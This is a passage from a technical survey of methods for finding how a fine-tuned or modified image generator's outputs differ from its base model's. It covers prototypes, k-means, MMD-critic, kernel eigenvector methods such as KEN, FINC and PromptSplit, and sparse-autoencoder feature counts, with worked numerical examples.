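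This formula treats all the images as independent, which paired images are not. Prototype C might have appeared in 50 new images and disappeared from none, or appeared in 1,050 and disappeared from 1,000. The totals are identical, but the first pattern would be a small and very consistent change. Gains and losses are easy to count separately with paired images, and the table should include both.

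The pairs also help with the last step, because an image that gained prototype A can be shown next to its partner from the base model. The viewer can then see what changed, not just what the modified images look like.

Showing only the best matches can make a prototype look more coherent than it is. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026), which uses prototypes to study the visual brain, has an optional step that displays 20 images chosen for strong activation and for similarity to one another in CLIP. These images look coherent partly because they were chosen to be similar. Adding some randomly chosen images that contain the prototype gives a fairer impression.

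### K-means centres

A simpler way to get prototypes is k-means. The user chooses a number of centres, and the program assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves every centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. This reduces

$$\sum_i \|x_i-c_{g(i)}\|^2$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $c_{g(i)}$ is the centre of its group. Each centre is a prototype, and the same frequency table applies.

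The method in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* computes its centres from the training images alone and then assigns the generated images to them. For two models, it is safer to compute the centres from both models' images together. If the centres came only from the base model's images, a kind of picture that only the modified model makes would have no centre of its own and would be assigned to the nearest existing group.

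A viewer needs an image to represent each centre, but averaging the pixels would only produce a blur. *Speed-Variation Distillation for Generative Modeling* (2026) instead uses the real image with the highest average CLIP similarity to all the others as its prototype. This method works equally well within a group.

*Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) gives one indication of how much information the averaging loses. It tested ways to identify which of 12 clusters of training images had most influenced a generated image, using models retrained without each cluster to determine the correct answer. Choosing the cluster whose centre was most similar in CLIP was right 15.2% of the time, and choosing the cluster that contained the most similar single image was right 17.8% of the time. Guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. The centres did nearly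 as well as the individual images, though neither did well.

How images are grouped depends on the encoder. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) looked at two groups of animal faces that DINOv2 separated better than CLIP did. In DINOv2, other members of each group were closer to its centre than random images, but in CLIP some random images were closer than the members. The groups were selected because the encoders disagreed about them, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

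K-means can also group the changes themselves. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, but with one model and two versions of each prompt. For a broad concept such as violence, they wrote 400 prompts with the concept and 400 matching prompts without it, then generated four images from each, using the same seeds for both versions. They subtracted the CLIP embeddings of images without the concept from those of images with it, clustered the differences and called the cluster centres prototypes. Steering generation away from these prototypes cut the share of images that a detector flagged as inappropriate from 35.6% to 5.2%, so the prototypes evidently captured much of what the concepts added.

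For a modified generator, the difference is the modified image's embedding minus that of its partner from the original model. Suppose fine-tuning gives the same warm tint to dogs, cars and beaches. Clustering the images would probably separate them by subject, while clustering the differences might put all three together. That works only if the tint shifts the embeddings of different subjects in a similar direction. Pairs with nearly identical embeddings should be left out, because the direction of a tiny difference is mostly noise.

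ProtoSim's main advantage over k-means on whole images is that it works with parts of images. Van Noord also argues that ProtoSim learns features and finds groups together, while clustering separates the two steps. But the experiments kept the transformer's weights fixed, so ProtoSim's features did not adapt to the comparison either. K-means on the same tokens would be a fair comparison, but van Noord did not test it. It would also be a sensible first method to try, since it needs no training run.

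### MMD-critic and its criticisms

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) choose real examples as prototypes. Their method, MMD-critic, comes from *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, the type of distance that KID also uses. From $n$ images, MMD-critic looks for a small subset $S$ that resembles the whole collection, by maximising

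$$J(S)=\frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)$$

where $k$ measures the similarity of two embeddings. The first term is high when the prototypes resemble many images, and the second lowers the score when they resemble each other. The program starts with no prototypes and keeps adding the image that raises $J$ the most. Under certain conditions on the similarities, this reaches at least 63% of the best possible value, as Jitkrittum (2017) explains in slides on the paper.

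Prototypes chosen this way favour the majority. Kim and colleagues therefore add criticisms, images that the prototypes represent badly. To find them, they compute

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}k(x,x_j)$$

which compares how common images like $x$ are in the collection and among the prototypes. Criticisms are images where $f$ is far from zero in either direction. A further term in the selection rewards variety, so that they don't all show the same thing.

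Suppose a set contains four images of dogs, with a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and one of a kite, with a similarity of 0 to the dogs. Every image has a similarity of 1 to itself. The first prototype is a dog, with $J = 0.48$. Adding a second dog raises $J$ to 0.53, while adding the kite would lower it to 0.44, so both prototypes are dogs. For the two remaining dogs $f$ is −0.16, and for the kite it is 0.20, so the kite becomes the first criticism.

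When the researchers ran MMD-critic on photographs of dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. They also labelled new handwritten digits by the nearest prototype, and made about as many errors as with competing selection methods, or fewer. A pilot study with four people suggested that criticisms also help viewers tell groups apart.

To compare two generators, one could compute $f$ with the first average over all the modified model's images and the second over all the base model's, so that high values mark the kinds of image that became more common. Methods that cluster such images with kernels are based on the same idea. One could instead choose prototypes from the base model's images and look for criticisms among the modified model's. This would find images unlike anything typical of the base model, but some could be unusual images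 that the base model also makes occasionally. Comparing the full sets avoids this problem.

MMD-critic has no random starting values, so the same images and the same similarity function always give the same prototypes, apart from ties. However, it selects whole images, so a viewer may not know which part of a prototype matters.

### How many prototypes to use

Van Noord used 8,192 prototypes, a number common in earlier work. He tested smaller numbers by training a simple classifier on ImageNet with the prototypes as its only input. Accuracy was 54.7% with 1,024 prototypes, 63.7% with 4,096 and 64.8% with 8,192. Larger numbers would have taken more computing time for little gain. But the test measures how well the prototypes preserve ImageNet's classes, and the best number for that may not be the best for finding drift.

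With too few prototypes, opposite changes can cancel out. If the modified model generates 300 more images of terriers and 300 fewer of poodles, a single prototype for dogs will show no change.

With too many prototypes, one change spreads over several of them. Suppose ten near-copies share the images of prototype A equally. Each would rise from 30 images to 60, and $z$ would fall from 10.2 to 3.2. Among 8,192 prototypes with no real change, about a dozen would by chance have a $z$ at least that far from zero, so the ten real ones would no longer stand out.

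*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) found that ProtoPNet's prototypes were often near-copies of one another. ProtoTree, a related classifier with a tenth as many prototypes, avoided this redundancy, but its prototypes were so varied that they were hard to relate to parts of particular images. Using fewer prototypes does not seem to make them more fragile, at least in classifiers. *ProtoPShare* (2020) changed the brightness, colours and perspective of test images, and under strong changes a classifier with 600 shared prototypes did slightly better than ProtoPNet with 1,600.

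The number of images also limits how many prototypes are practical. A comparison of 10,000 pairs has 20,000 images, which ProtoSim would turn into nearly four million tokens, or about 480 for each of 8,192 prototypes. K-means on whole images would have only 20,000 embeddings, so 8,192 centres would get two or three images each. With 200 centres, the average would be 100.

Kim and colleagues left the choice of the number of prototypes to future work, and no general rule has emerged from these studies. A practical approach is to run the analysis with several numbers, say 50, 200 and 800 centres for k-means, and focus mainly on changes that appear in more than one run. Prototypes with similar vectors and similar changes can be merged before the count.

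### Whether the same prototypes come back

ProtoSim and k-means both start from random values, and ProtoSim also uses random crops and noise during training. A second run of either method can therefore group the same images differently. Van Noord reports no repeated runs, so the stability of ProtoSim's prototypes is unknown.

This is easy to check on a given set of images by training twice and matching each prototype from the first run with the one from the second whose images overlap with it most. If prototype A occurs in 900 images and its closest match in 850, with 700 in common, the overlap is 700 out of 1,050 different images, or 67%. The match should also double in frequency, as A did. If A's images are instead spread over five prototypes with no clear trend, the original finding probably depended on how the first run happened to divide the images.

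### Prototypes for parts, blur and colour

Most of ProtoSim's prototypes stand for parts of images. Van Noord found a sharp division between prototypes that replace the class token and prototypes that replace the tokens of single squares, with few doing both. One prototype of the second kind responded to bare arms and legs. Maps of its activity in photographs of people showed mainly the limbs, and it also responded to mannequins and statues. For a modified generator, such maps could show that otherwise unrelated pictures share a change in the hands.

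The prototypes often follow familiar categories. For 874 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the class's most frequent prototype occurred more often there than in any other class. Most of the remaining classes closely resembled another class, as huskies resemble malamutes. But some prototypes captured motion blur or a shallow depth of field across many subjects. These are useful for studying drift, since fine-tuning can change the look of images without changing what they depict.

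Hard assignment makes such properties easy to miss. Each square gets only one prototype, so a blurred patch of fur may count as fur or as blur, but not both. If a modification softens every image slightly, patches of fur, grass and brick may each move to a different prototype, and the table will show many small changes instead of one large one. A tint may not show up at all, because DINO's training, like DINOv2's, includes altered colours. Laria and colleagues' customisation study introduced the Color Drift Index, which can detect a tint because it compares pixel colours directly. In their experiments, it averaged 0.56 after DreamBooth, compared with 0.11 between two sets of base-model images generated with different seeds.

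## Clustering the images that one model makes more often

Differential clustering first subtracts one model's images from the other's, then looks for groups only in what remains. Prototype methods instead sort all the images into groups and count the images in each, so most of their prototypes represent kinds of image that did not change. Differential clustering needs no labels, and the user doesn't have to choose the number of groups in advance.

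### The kernel covariance difference

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two embeddings are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. A kernel like this one is always the dot product of two longer lists of numbers, $k(x,y)=\phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)$, where $\phi(x)$ contains the features of $x$. Every list of features has length 1, and the features of two very different images are nearly at right angles.

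The kernel covariance matrix of $n$ images is the average of all products between features:

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top$$

Unlike the covariance in FID, it is computed without first subtracting the mean. For the modified model's matrix $C_m$ and the base model's matrix $C_b$, the difference is

$$\Lambda=C_m-\rho\,C_b$$

where the weight $\rho$ sets how much more common a kind of image must be in the modified model to count.

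An eigenvector of $\Lambda$ is a direction $w$ that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, so that $\Lambda w=\lambda w$. The number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If $w$ has length 1, then

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\bigl(w\cdot\phi(m_i)\bigr)^2-\frac{\rho}{n}\sum_{i}\bigl(w\cdot\phi(b_i)\bigr)^2$$

where $m_i$ and $b_i$ are the embeddings of the modified and base images. Call $w\cdot\phi(x)$ the score of image $x$ on $w$. The eigenvalue compares the average squared scores of the two sets, and the top eigenvector is the direction with the largest possible gap in favour of the modified model. If $w$ points at teapots and all other images are at right angles to it, the average squared score is simply the share of teapots. A positive eigenvalue therefore points to something the modified model makes more than $\rho$ times as often.

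### An example with three kinds of image

Suppose the two models make beaches, kitchens in daylight and kitchens in lamplight:

| Kind of image | Share in modified model | Share in base model | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Kitchen in daylight | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Kitchen in lamplight | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The eigenvalues hold for $\rho=1$ if all images of one kind have the same feature vector and the vectors of the three kinds are at right angles to each other. Both matrices then have the shares on their diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and each eigenvector points along the feature vector of exactly one kind. The eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue corresponds to the lamplit kitchens.

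Two kinds of kitchen would probably have similar embeddings, however. Let their cosine similarity be 0.8, with beaches still at right angles to both. In the plane of the two kitchens, daylight can be (1, 0) and lamplight (0.8, 0.6), which gives

$$\Lambda=0.2\begin{pmatrix}0.64&0.48\\0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}-0.2\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.072&0.096\\0.096&0.072\end{pmatrix}$$

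The eigenvalues shrink to 0.12 and −0.12. The eigenvector for 0.12 is about (0.45, 0.89). Lamplit kitchens score 0.89 on it and daylit kitchens score 0.45, so it mixes the two kinds. On the eigenvector for −0.12, the scores are reversed.

If a share $s$ of the images changes from one kind to another, and the two kinds have similarity $c$, the eigenvalues are $\pm s\sqrt{1-c^2}$. For example, if a fifth of the images change and the similarity is 0.99, the eigenvalues are only ±0.028. A small eigenvalue can therefore mean that a few images changed a lot or that many changed a little. The second case matters for fine-tuned models, which often make almost the same picture as before.

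An eigenvector can also mix kinds of images that have nothing in common. Suppose lamplit kitchens and snowy roofs both became more common by 0.1. Both eigenvalues would be 0.1, and any two perpendicular mixtures of the two directions would be equally valid eigenvectors. The top images for one eigenvector could be half kitchens and half roofs. Exact ties are rare in real data, but when two eigenvalues are close, chance can decide the mixture. Clustering the images by their scores on both eigenvectors would separate the kitchens from the roofs.

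### The weight on the base model, and the use of pairs

A prototype that doubles from 3% to 6% of the images would have an eigenvalue of about $0.06-0.03\rho$, which is 0.03 for $\rho=1$ and 0 for $\rho=2$. Van Noord's 95% rule corresponds to $\rho=19$ for sets of equal size, so it misses this doubling too. A weight of $\rho=1$ is therefore the natural choice for studying drift. It also removes the need for a second run, because the negative eigenvalues then correspond to the kinds of image that became rarer.

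Paired images give another reason to use a weight of 1. If both models make the same image from the same prompt and seed, its contributions to $C_m$ and $C_b$ cancel exactly, so only the changed pairs affect $\Lambda$. With unpaired images, even two sets from the same unmodified model would differ by chance and produce some positive eigenvalues.

The subtraction also removes changes that only reshuffle the images among seeds. If one seed's image changes from a terrier to a poodle and another's changes from that poodle to that terrier, both pairs have high change scores but $\Lambda$ stays the same.

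A positive eigenvalue can arise by chance. When $\rho=1$, the squared eigenvalues sum to a squared maximum mean discrepancy, which can be used to test whether the difference is significant.

### KEN

Zhang, Li and Farnia (2024) developed this subtraction in *An Interpretable Evaluation of Entropy-based Novelty of Generative Models* to measure how much of a generator's output is missing from a reference set. They proved that the positive eigenvalues approximate the differences in share if each kind of image forms a tight cluster relative to $\sigma$ and the clusters lie far apart. The kitchens with a similarity of 0.8 violate the second condition.

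Their Kernel-based Entropic Novelty score, or KEN, condenses the positive eigenvalues into one number:

$$\mathrm{KEN}=\sum_i\lambda_i\log\frac{S}{\lambda_i},\qquad S=\sum_i\lambda_i$$

KEN is the total excess $S$ multiplied by the entropy of the new kinds, which is high when there are many of them in similar amounts. In a test with artificial points in a plane, adding two more new clusters raised KEN from 0.74 to 1.40. The entropy makes KEN a poor measure of drift, and the separate eigenvalues are more useful. The kitchen example has only one positive eigenvalue, so KEN is 0.2 × log 1 = 0, even though a fifth of the modified model's images are of a new kind.

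The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, so nobody can write down $\Lambda$ itself. Zhang, Li and Farnia showed that a matrix of similarities between the images has the same nonzero eigenvalues:

$$\begin{pmatrix}K_{mm}&\sqrt{\rho}\,K_{mb}\\-\sqrt{\rho}\,K_{mb}^\top&-\rho\,K_{bb}\end{pmatrix}$$

$K_{mm}$ holds the similarities among the images from the modified model, $K_{bb}$ those among the images from the base model, and $K_{mb}$ those between the two sets. All three are divided by the number of images per set. Each entry of an eigenvector corresponds to one image, and the images with the largest entries form the group.

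The researchers compared five generators trained on photographs of faces, using 5,000 images per set. InsGen generated more images of people in sunglasses than a latent diffusion model did, and StyleGAN2 generated more images of children than VDVAE did. But the method is slow for large sets. Ten thousand pairs need a matrix with 20,000 rows, and computing time grows with the cube of the number of images, so doubling the number of pairs makes the calculation take about eight times as long.

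### FINC and random Fourier features

In *Unveiling Differences in Generative Models*, Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2024) avoided most of this computation with a method called Fourier-based Identification of Novel Clusters (FINC). It replaces the infinite list of features with a few thousand random ones.

The method uses the fact that a Gaussian kernel is an average of waves. If the entries of a vector $\omega$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sigma$, the average of $\cos(\omega\cdot(x-y))$ over all such vectors is exactly $k(x,y)$. With $r$ random vectors, the features

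$$\phi_r(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt r}\bigl[\cos(\omega_1\cdot x),\ \sin(\omega_1\cdot x),\ \dots,\ \cos(\omega_r\cdot x),\ \sin(\omega_r\cdot x)\bigr]$$

have a dot product that equals the average over those $r$ waves, because $\cos a\cos b+\sin a\sin b=\cos(a-b)$. For $r=2{,}000$, the typical error in a single similarity is at most about 0.016.

FINC then works as follows:

1. Turn every image into an embedding. Zhang, Jalali and colleagues mostly use DINOv2.
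2. Choose $\sigma$, $\rho$ and $r$, and draw the $r$ random vectors once for both models.
3. Compute the $2r$ features of each image and add their products to the running average for its model.
4. Subtract $\rho$ times the base model's matrix from the modified model's matrix.
5. Compute the eigenvectors of the difference and keep those with positive eigenvalues, largest first.
6. Score every image on each eigenvector and show the images with the highest scores.

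With $r=2{,}000$ the matrix has 4,000 rows regardless of the number of images, and the program never has to hold all the images in memory at once. The table shows the effect on running time, measured on ImageNet with a graphics card. The KEN column is for a faster variant that first makes the matrix symmetric.

| Images per set | KEN | FINC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| 5,000 | 3.2 s | 1.6 s |
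| 10,000 | 16.7 s | 3.1 s |
| 25,000 | out of memory | 7.6 s |
| 250,000 | out of memory | 74.3 s |

For a few thousand images, KEN is therefore still practical and avoids the random approximation.

Zhang, Jalali and colleagues prove that the number of random vectors needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of images. But the guarantee is weak at the settings they used. For 50,000 images per set, $\rho=1$ and 95% confidence, their formula only limits the total error in the eigenvalues to about 2.3, and no eigenvalue can exceed 1. Their measured estimate is better evidence, since it put the approximation error below 1% for $r=2{,}000$.

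### What FINC found

To test FINC on a known difference, the researchers split a collection of handwritten digits in half. They left one half grey as the reference and coloured half the images in the other, using a different colour for each digit. FINC's top ten groups were the ten coloured digits. The test was easy because the colours were vivid and the embeddings were the raw pixels, which record colour directly. Another test compared images of cats, dogs and wild animals with a reference collection of dogs, and the top groups matched the animals missing from the reference.

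Among generators trained on photographs of faces, FINC with $\rho=5$ found a group that made up about 0.013% of StyleGAN-XL's images and 0.0025% of another generator's. In a sample of 50,000 images, that would be about six images against one, so confirming such a finding would take many more images. Among generators trained on ImageNet, FINC found no kind of image that DiT-XL made five times as often as a latent diffusion model.

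FINC reports that the text-to-image generator GigaGAN made more bathrooms than appear in the COCO photographs, and fewer zebras, giraffes and trains. If the prompts were the captions of those photographs, as is usual with COCO, GigaGAN was prompted for zebras as many times as there were zebra photographs. The shortage would then mean that its zebras looked unlike the photographed ones, or that it failed to draw them. A base model and its modified version are likewise given identical prompts, so their images mostly show the same subjects. A kind of image that becomes more common after the modification will therefore often be the same subject with a new look.

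FINC can also compare images grouped by a score. Zhang, Jalali and colleagues used CLIP to rate how well images from three text-to-image generators matched their captions, then ran FINC on the top and bottom fifths. Zebras, cats and dogs were typical of the top fifth, while buses and electronic devices were typical of the bottom. Replacing the caption score with a measure of how much each image changed would show which kinds of image a modification affects most. The researchers did not try this, and none of their experiments compared a generator with a modified copy of itself.

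The researchers report that FINC's groups were more coherent than those from methods that score images one by one and then cluster the unusual ones. KEN's groups were also mostly coherent, but a few contained more than one kind of image. The researchers compared the groups by eye, and FINC had 50,000 images per set while the other methods had 10,000, so some of FINC's advantage may come from the extra data.

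### What the viewer receives

For each eigenvector, a viewer typically sees an eigenvalue and a grid of the about nine highest-scoring images. The output does not include a name for the group. In the example with similar kitchens, the grid would probably contain only lamplit kitchens, so the viewer would not notice that daylit kitchens also score 0.45.

The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so a program could return $-w$ and put the group at the bottom of the ranking. Flipping the sign when the scores largest in absolute value are negative prevents this.

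In FINC, an image can score highly on several eigenvectors, so a blurred picture of a dog could belong partly to a group of dogs and partly to a group of blurred pictures. ProtoSim instead assigns each square of an image to one prototype. FINC can also score images that weren't used in the calculation, because its eigenvectors are defined by features rather than by particular images, and this makes it easy to check a group on new images.

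The groups depend on the kernel width $\sigma$. Halving $\sigma$ raises every similarity to the fourth power. If the Gaussian kernel gives the two kinds of kitchen a similarity of 0.8, a kernel half as wide gives them 0.41, and the eigenvalues grow from ±0.12 to ±0.18, which makes the two kinds easier to tell apart. But real lamplit kitchens also differ from one another, and a similarity of 0.9 between two of them would fall to 0.66. With an even narrower kernel, they would split into many small groups. Zhang, Jalali and colleagues tried widths of 5, 15 and 25 and found that smaller widths gave specific groups of similar images, while larger widths gave broad, varied ones. They chose the smallest width that kept a measure of variance below 0.01. Such a rule makes the choice less arbitrary, but running FINC at two or three widths shows which groups depend on the width.

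The choice of encoder also affects which groups are found. When the researchers compared GigaGAN with COCO using two other encoders, SwAV and ResNet50, the top two groups were the same but the third differed. They conclude that FINC is not biased towards a particular encoder, but three groups are limited evidence for that. A warm tint, for example, could easily produce a high eigenvalue with raw pixels and a very low one with DINOv2.

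*Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* uses a similar subtraction to compare encoders. It embeds the same images with two encoders, computes a similarity matrix for each, and subtracts one matrix from the other. The eigenvectors of the difference identify groups of images that only one encoder clusters together. Running this on the pooled images of a base and a modified model could show a user which groups to trust less because they depend on the choice of encoder.

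### PromptSplit

FINC ignores the prompts, so it would miss the modified model that draws a clock for every teapot prompt and a teapot for every clock prompt. Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia (2026), in *PromptSplit*, address this by comparing prompts and images together. Their method multiplies two kernels:

$$k\bigl((t,x),(t',x')\bigr)=k_T(t,t')\,k_X(x,x')$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are embeddings of prompts and $x$ and $x'$ are embeddings of images. Two examples now count as similar only if both their prompts and their images are similar. *SPARKE* (2025), which uses the same product to make generated images more varied, points out that multiplying two valid kernel matrices entry by entry always gives another valid one.

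With equal numbers of the two prompts, and with teapots and clocks at right angles in both kernels, the swap looks like this:

| Prompt | Image | Share in modified model | Share in base model | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | Teapot | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Teapot | Clock | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Clock | Teapot | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Clock | Clock | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Without the prompts, both models make half teapots and half clocks, and all the eigenvalues are zero.

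PromptSplit multiplies every prompt feature by every image feature to get the joint features. Even if the features are just embeddings of 512 numbers each, there are 262,144 products, far too many for a matrix with a row for each. For small samples, PromptSplit works with the similarities between examples instead, as KEN does. For larger samples, it again uses random features, such as the cosine and sine of $\omega_t\cdot t+\omega_x\cdot x$, where $\omega_t$ and $\omega_x$ are random vectors for the prompt and the image. On 10,000 COCO captions, the exact version took 903 seconds and the version with 3,000 random features took 158 seconds. On 30,000 captions, the random version took 207 seconds.

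Lotfian and colleagues prove a bound on the approximation error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt r$, where $r$ is the number of features, so halving the bound takes four times as many features. The abstract of the first version gives a faster rate, $1/r^2$, which the theorem does not support. The proof also applies an inequality for symmetric matrices to a matrix that isn't symmetric, a problem that the FINC paper explicitly works around. The tests with different numbers of features are more convincing. In a comparison of Stable Diffusion XL with PixArt-Σ, another text-to-image generator, the top groups were almost identical with 3,000 and 5,000 features. With 800, the main groups still appeared, but the smaller ones were noisier.

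### Tests of PromptSplit with known differences

One test of PromptSplit used 20 prompts, each asking for one of the ten digits in grey or in colour, with 1,000 images per prompt. The researchers assembled two sets of images, deliberately using grey digits for the coloured 5 to 9 prompts in one set and coloured digits for the grey 0 to 4 prompts in the other. PromptSplit's top ten groups corresponded exactly to the ten mismatched prompts.

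Another test more closely resembles a modified generator that changes only some subjects. The researchers used Stable Diffusion XL to make a reference set of photorealistic cityscapes, forests and mountains. In the other set, the cityscapes were oil paintings, the forests were pop art, and the mountains were still photorealistic. Two eigenvalues stood out from the rest, one for the cityscapes and one for the forests.

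In a simulation with eight clusters of artificial embeddings per set, changing $k$ of the clusters gave $k$ large positive eigenvalues and $k$ large negative ones. When all the clusters matched, the eigenvalues were close to zero.

In these tests, PromptSplit recovered large differences and ignored a subject that stayed the same, but it may not have needed the prompts to do so. FINC should be able to find the same differences from the images alone, because every grey digit was more common in one of the digit sets and only one of the style sets contained oil paintings and pop art. A swap like the one between teapots and clocks would have been a better test of what the prompts add.

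### PromptSplit on two real generators

Lotfian and colleagues also compared PixArt-Σ with Stable Diffusion XL on prompts for nine occupations, with 500 images for each. The images of nurses differed most, with an eigenvalue of about 0.065, and those of judges differed little, at about 0.016. Each occupation accounts for a ninth of the images, so an eigenvalue could reach about 0.11 if the two models' images of that occupation had nothing in common. For carpenters and teachers, they saw differences in the people's age or gender.

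On the COCO captions, the largest disagreements included the geometry of tennis courts and the placement of plates. The main groups were visible with 5,000 to 10,000 captions, though some contained flaws. With 30,000 or more, the top three to five groups hardly changed. Comparing a lightly modified model with its base model will probably take more images, because the two differ less than two unrelated generators do.

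Lotfian and colleagues call the eigenvectors "soft modes of discrepancy", since an example can belong to several of them to different degrees. A viewer sees the prompts that belong most strongly to each one, together with both models' images. The prompts make it much easier to tell where the models differ, but the viewer still has to work out how, such as whether the nurses differ in their age, their uniforms or the light in the room. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text to Image Models* (2025) instead searches jointly for the visual attribute and the prompts that trigger it.

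## Counting visual features before and after fine-tuning or concept erasure

A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents an image's embedding as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. One feature might respond to palm trees and another to wood grain. Researchers can average each feature's activity over the base model's images and over the modified model's images to see which features became stronger or weaker. The autoencoder learns its list without labels, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which features to look for.

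ProtoSim assigns each square of an image one prototype, but several features can be active for the same square, so a blurred patch of fur can activate both a fur feature and a blur feature.

### From an embedding to a list of features

The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an embedding $a$ into a list of activities $z_k$, one per feature. The decoder multiplies each activity by that feature's direction $d_k$ and adds up the results:

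$$\hat a=\sum_k z_k\,d_k$$

Training adjusts both halves to make $\|a-\hat a\|^2$ small, on the condition that no activity is negative and only a few are above zero.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The embedding (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. If only one feature may be active, the autoencoder has to use the third. Because of this limit, features tend to represent combinations that recur in many images, which are often things a person would recognise.

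DINOv2 produces one embedding for each square of an image, so the program runs the autoencoder on every square and combines the results into one activity value for each feature in each image.

### What four generators suppress and exaggerate

In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) used this method to compare generated images with photographs. Their autoencoder has 32,000 features, of which at most five are active for each square. They trained it on DINOv2 embeddings of 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. Then they took 10,000 captioned photographs from LAION, a web collection used to train many generators, and used Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky to generate images from each caption.

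For feature $k$, with activity $\xi_k(x)$ in a photograph and $\xi_k(x')$ in a generated image, the score is

$$\delta(k)=\sigma\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x')]-\mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x)]\bigr),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A score of 0.5 means that a feature's average activity is the same in both sets. Bohacek and colleagues call a feature suppressed if it scores below 0.1 and exaggerated if it scores above 0.9. They call both kinds *conceptual blindspots*.

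The generators suppressed features such as bird feeders, DVD discs and the blank white areas of documents, and exaggerated wood textures in the background, palm trees and dark shadows under animals. Some features were missing from only one generator's images. For example, Kandinsky left out a pan that the other three drew. The scores of the two Stable Diffusion versions had a correlation of 0.82, while those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a correlation of only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's.

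Bohacek and colleagues tested two of these findings with new prompts, which makes those two more convincing than the rest. They asked ChatGPT for 50 prompts about bird feeders and generated five images for each. Kandinsky failed to draw a complete bird feeder, but Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had no such blindspot according to the scores, could draw one. For glossy DVD discs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed and Kandinsky succeeded.

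The autoencoder outputs numbers without names, so the researchers named the features themselves after looking at the images, and the areas within them, where each was most active. They also tried using ChatGPT to do this. They gave it a picture with a heat map over the wooden background, but it described a ring in the foreground and recognised the wood only after they masked everything else.

One of their experiments used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned on human preferences. Feature by feature, its images were typically closer to the photographs than the base model's were. But this comparison doesn't show which features the tuning changed, because it measures each model's distance from the photographs, and two models can be equally far from a photograph in different directions.

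### What a score of 0.1 or 0.9 means

A score of 0.9 means that a feature's average activity rose by 2.2, since $\sigma(2.2)\approx0.9$, not that the feature is nine times as common. The appendix adds a temperature, which normally divides the difference before $\sigma$ is applied. A rise of 1.76 would then give the same score at the temperature of 0.8 used for the main scores, as would a rise of 0.88 at the temperature of 0.4 used in another analysis.

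This matters for rare features. According to the appendix, the highest scores reach about 10. Suppose a feature has an activity of 10 in 1% of the base images and vanishes from the modified ones. Its average falls from 0.1 to 0, and its score is about 0.47. The original analysis must have scaled or averaged the activities differently for something as rare as a bird feeder to score below 0.1, so the two thresholds can't simply be reused elsewhere.

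Paired images offer a better scale, which is the average difference in a feature's activity (modified image minus base image) divided by the standard error of that average. The vanished feature differs by −10 in 100 of 10,000 pairs and by 0 in the others, so its average difference is −0.1 with a standard error of 0.01, or ten standard errors below zero. A common feature might also change by 0.1 on average, but if its differences have a standard deviation of 5 across pairs, that change is only two standard errors from zero. With 32,000 features, hundreds would reach that level by chance.

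Bohacek and colleagues prove a limit on the sampling error of a score, although the exponent in their formula is too large by a factor of two. With the exponent corrected and activities between 0 and 10, a single feature's score computed from 10,000 pairs has less than a 4% chance of being off by more than 0.05. That is accurate enough for scores near 0.1 or 0.9, but not for the small shifts that a light modification may cause.

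### Whether another training run finds the same features

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so a second run on the same embeddings can produce a different list of features. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) found that small changes to the training images can also alter the list considerably. To address this, it requires every feature direction to be a weighted average of real embeddings. Bohacek and colleagues adopted this constraint to make their results independent of the random starting weights.

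*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) casts doubt on that reasoning. The study matched features from different runs on DINOv2 embeddings and measured how badly they matched, so lower scores mean more stable features. Ordinary autoencoders with random starts scored 0.433 and archetypal ones 0.243, but ordinary autoencoders that all started from the same k-means centres scored 0.068 without any constraint. The stability apparently came from the shared starting point. Such runs may agree because none of them moved far from where they started, so their agreement is weak evidence that the features belong to the images.

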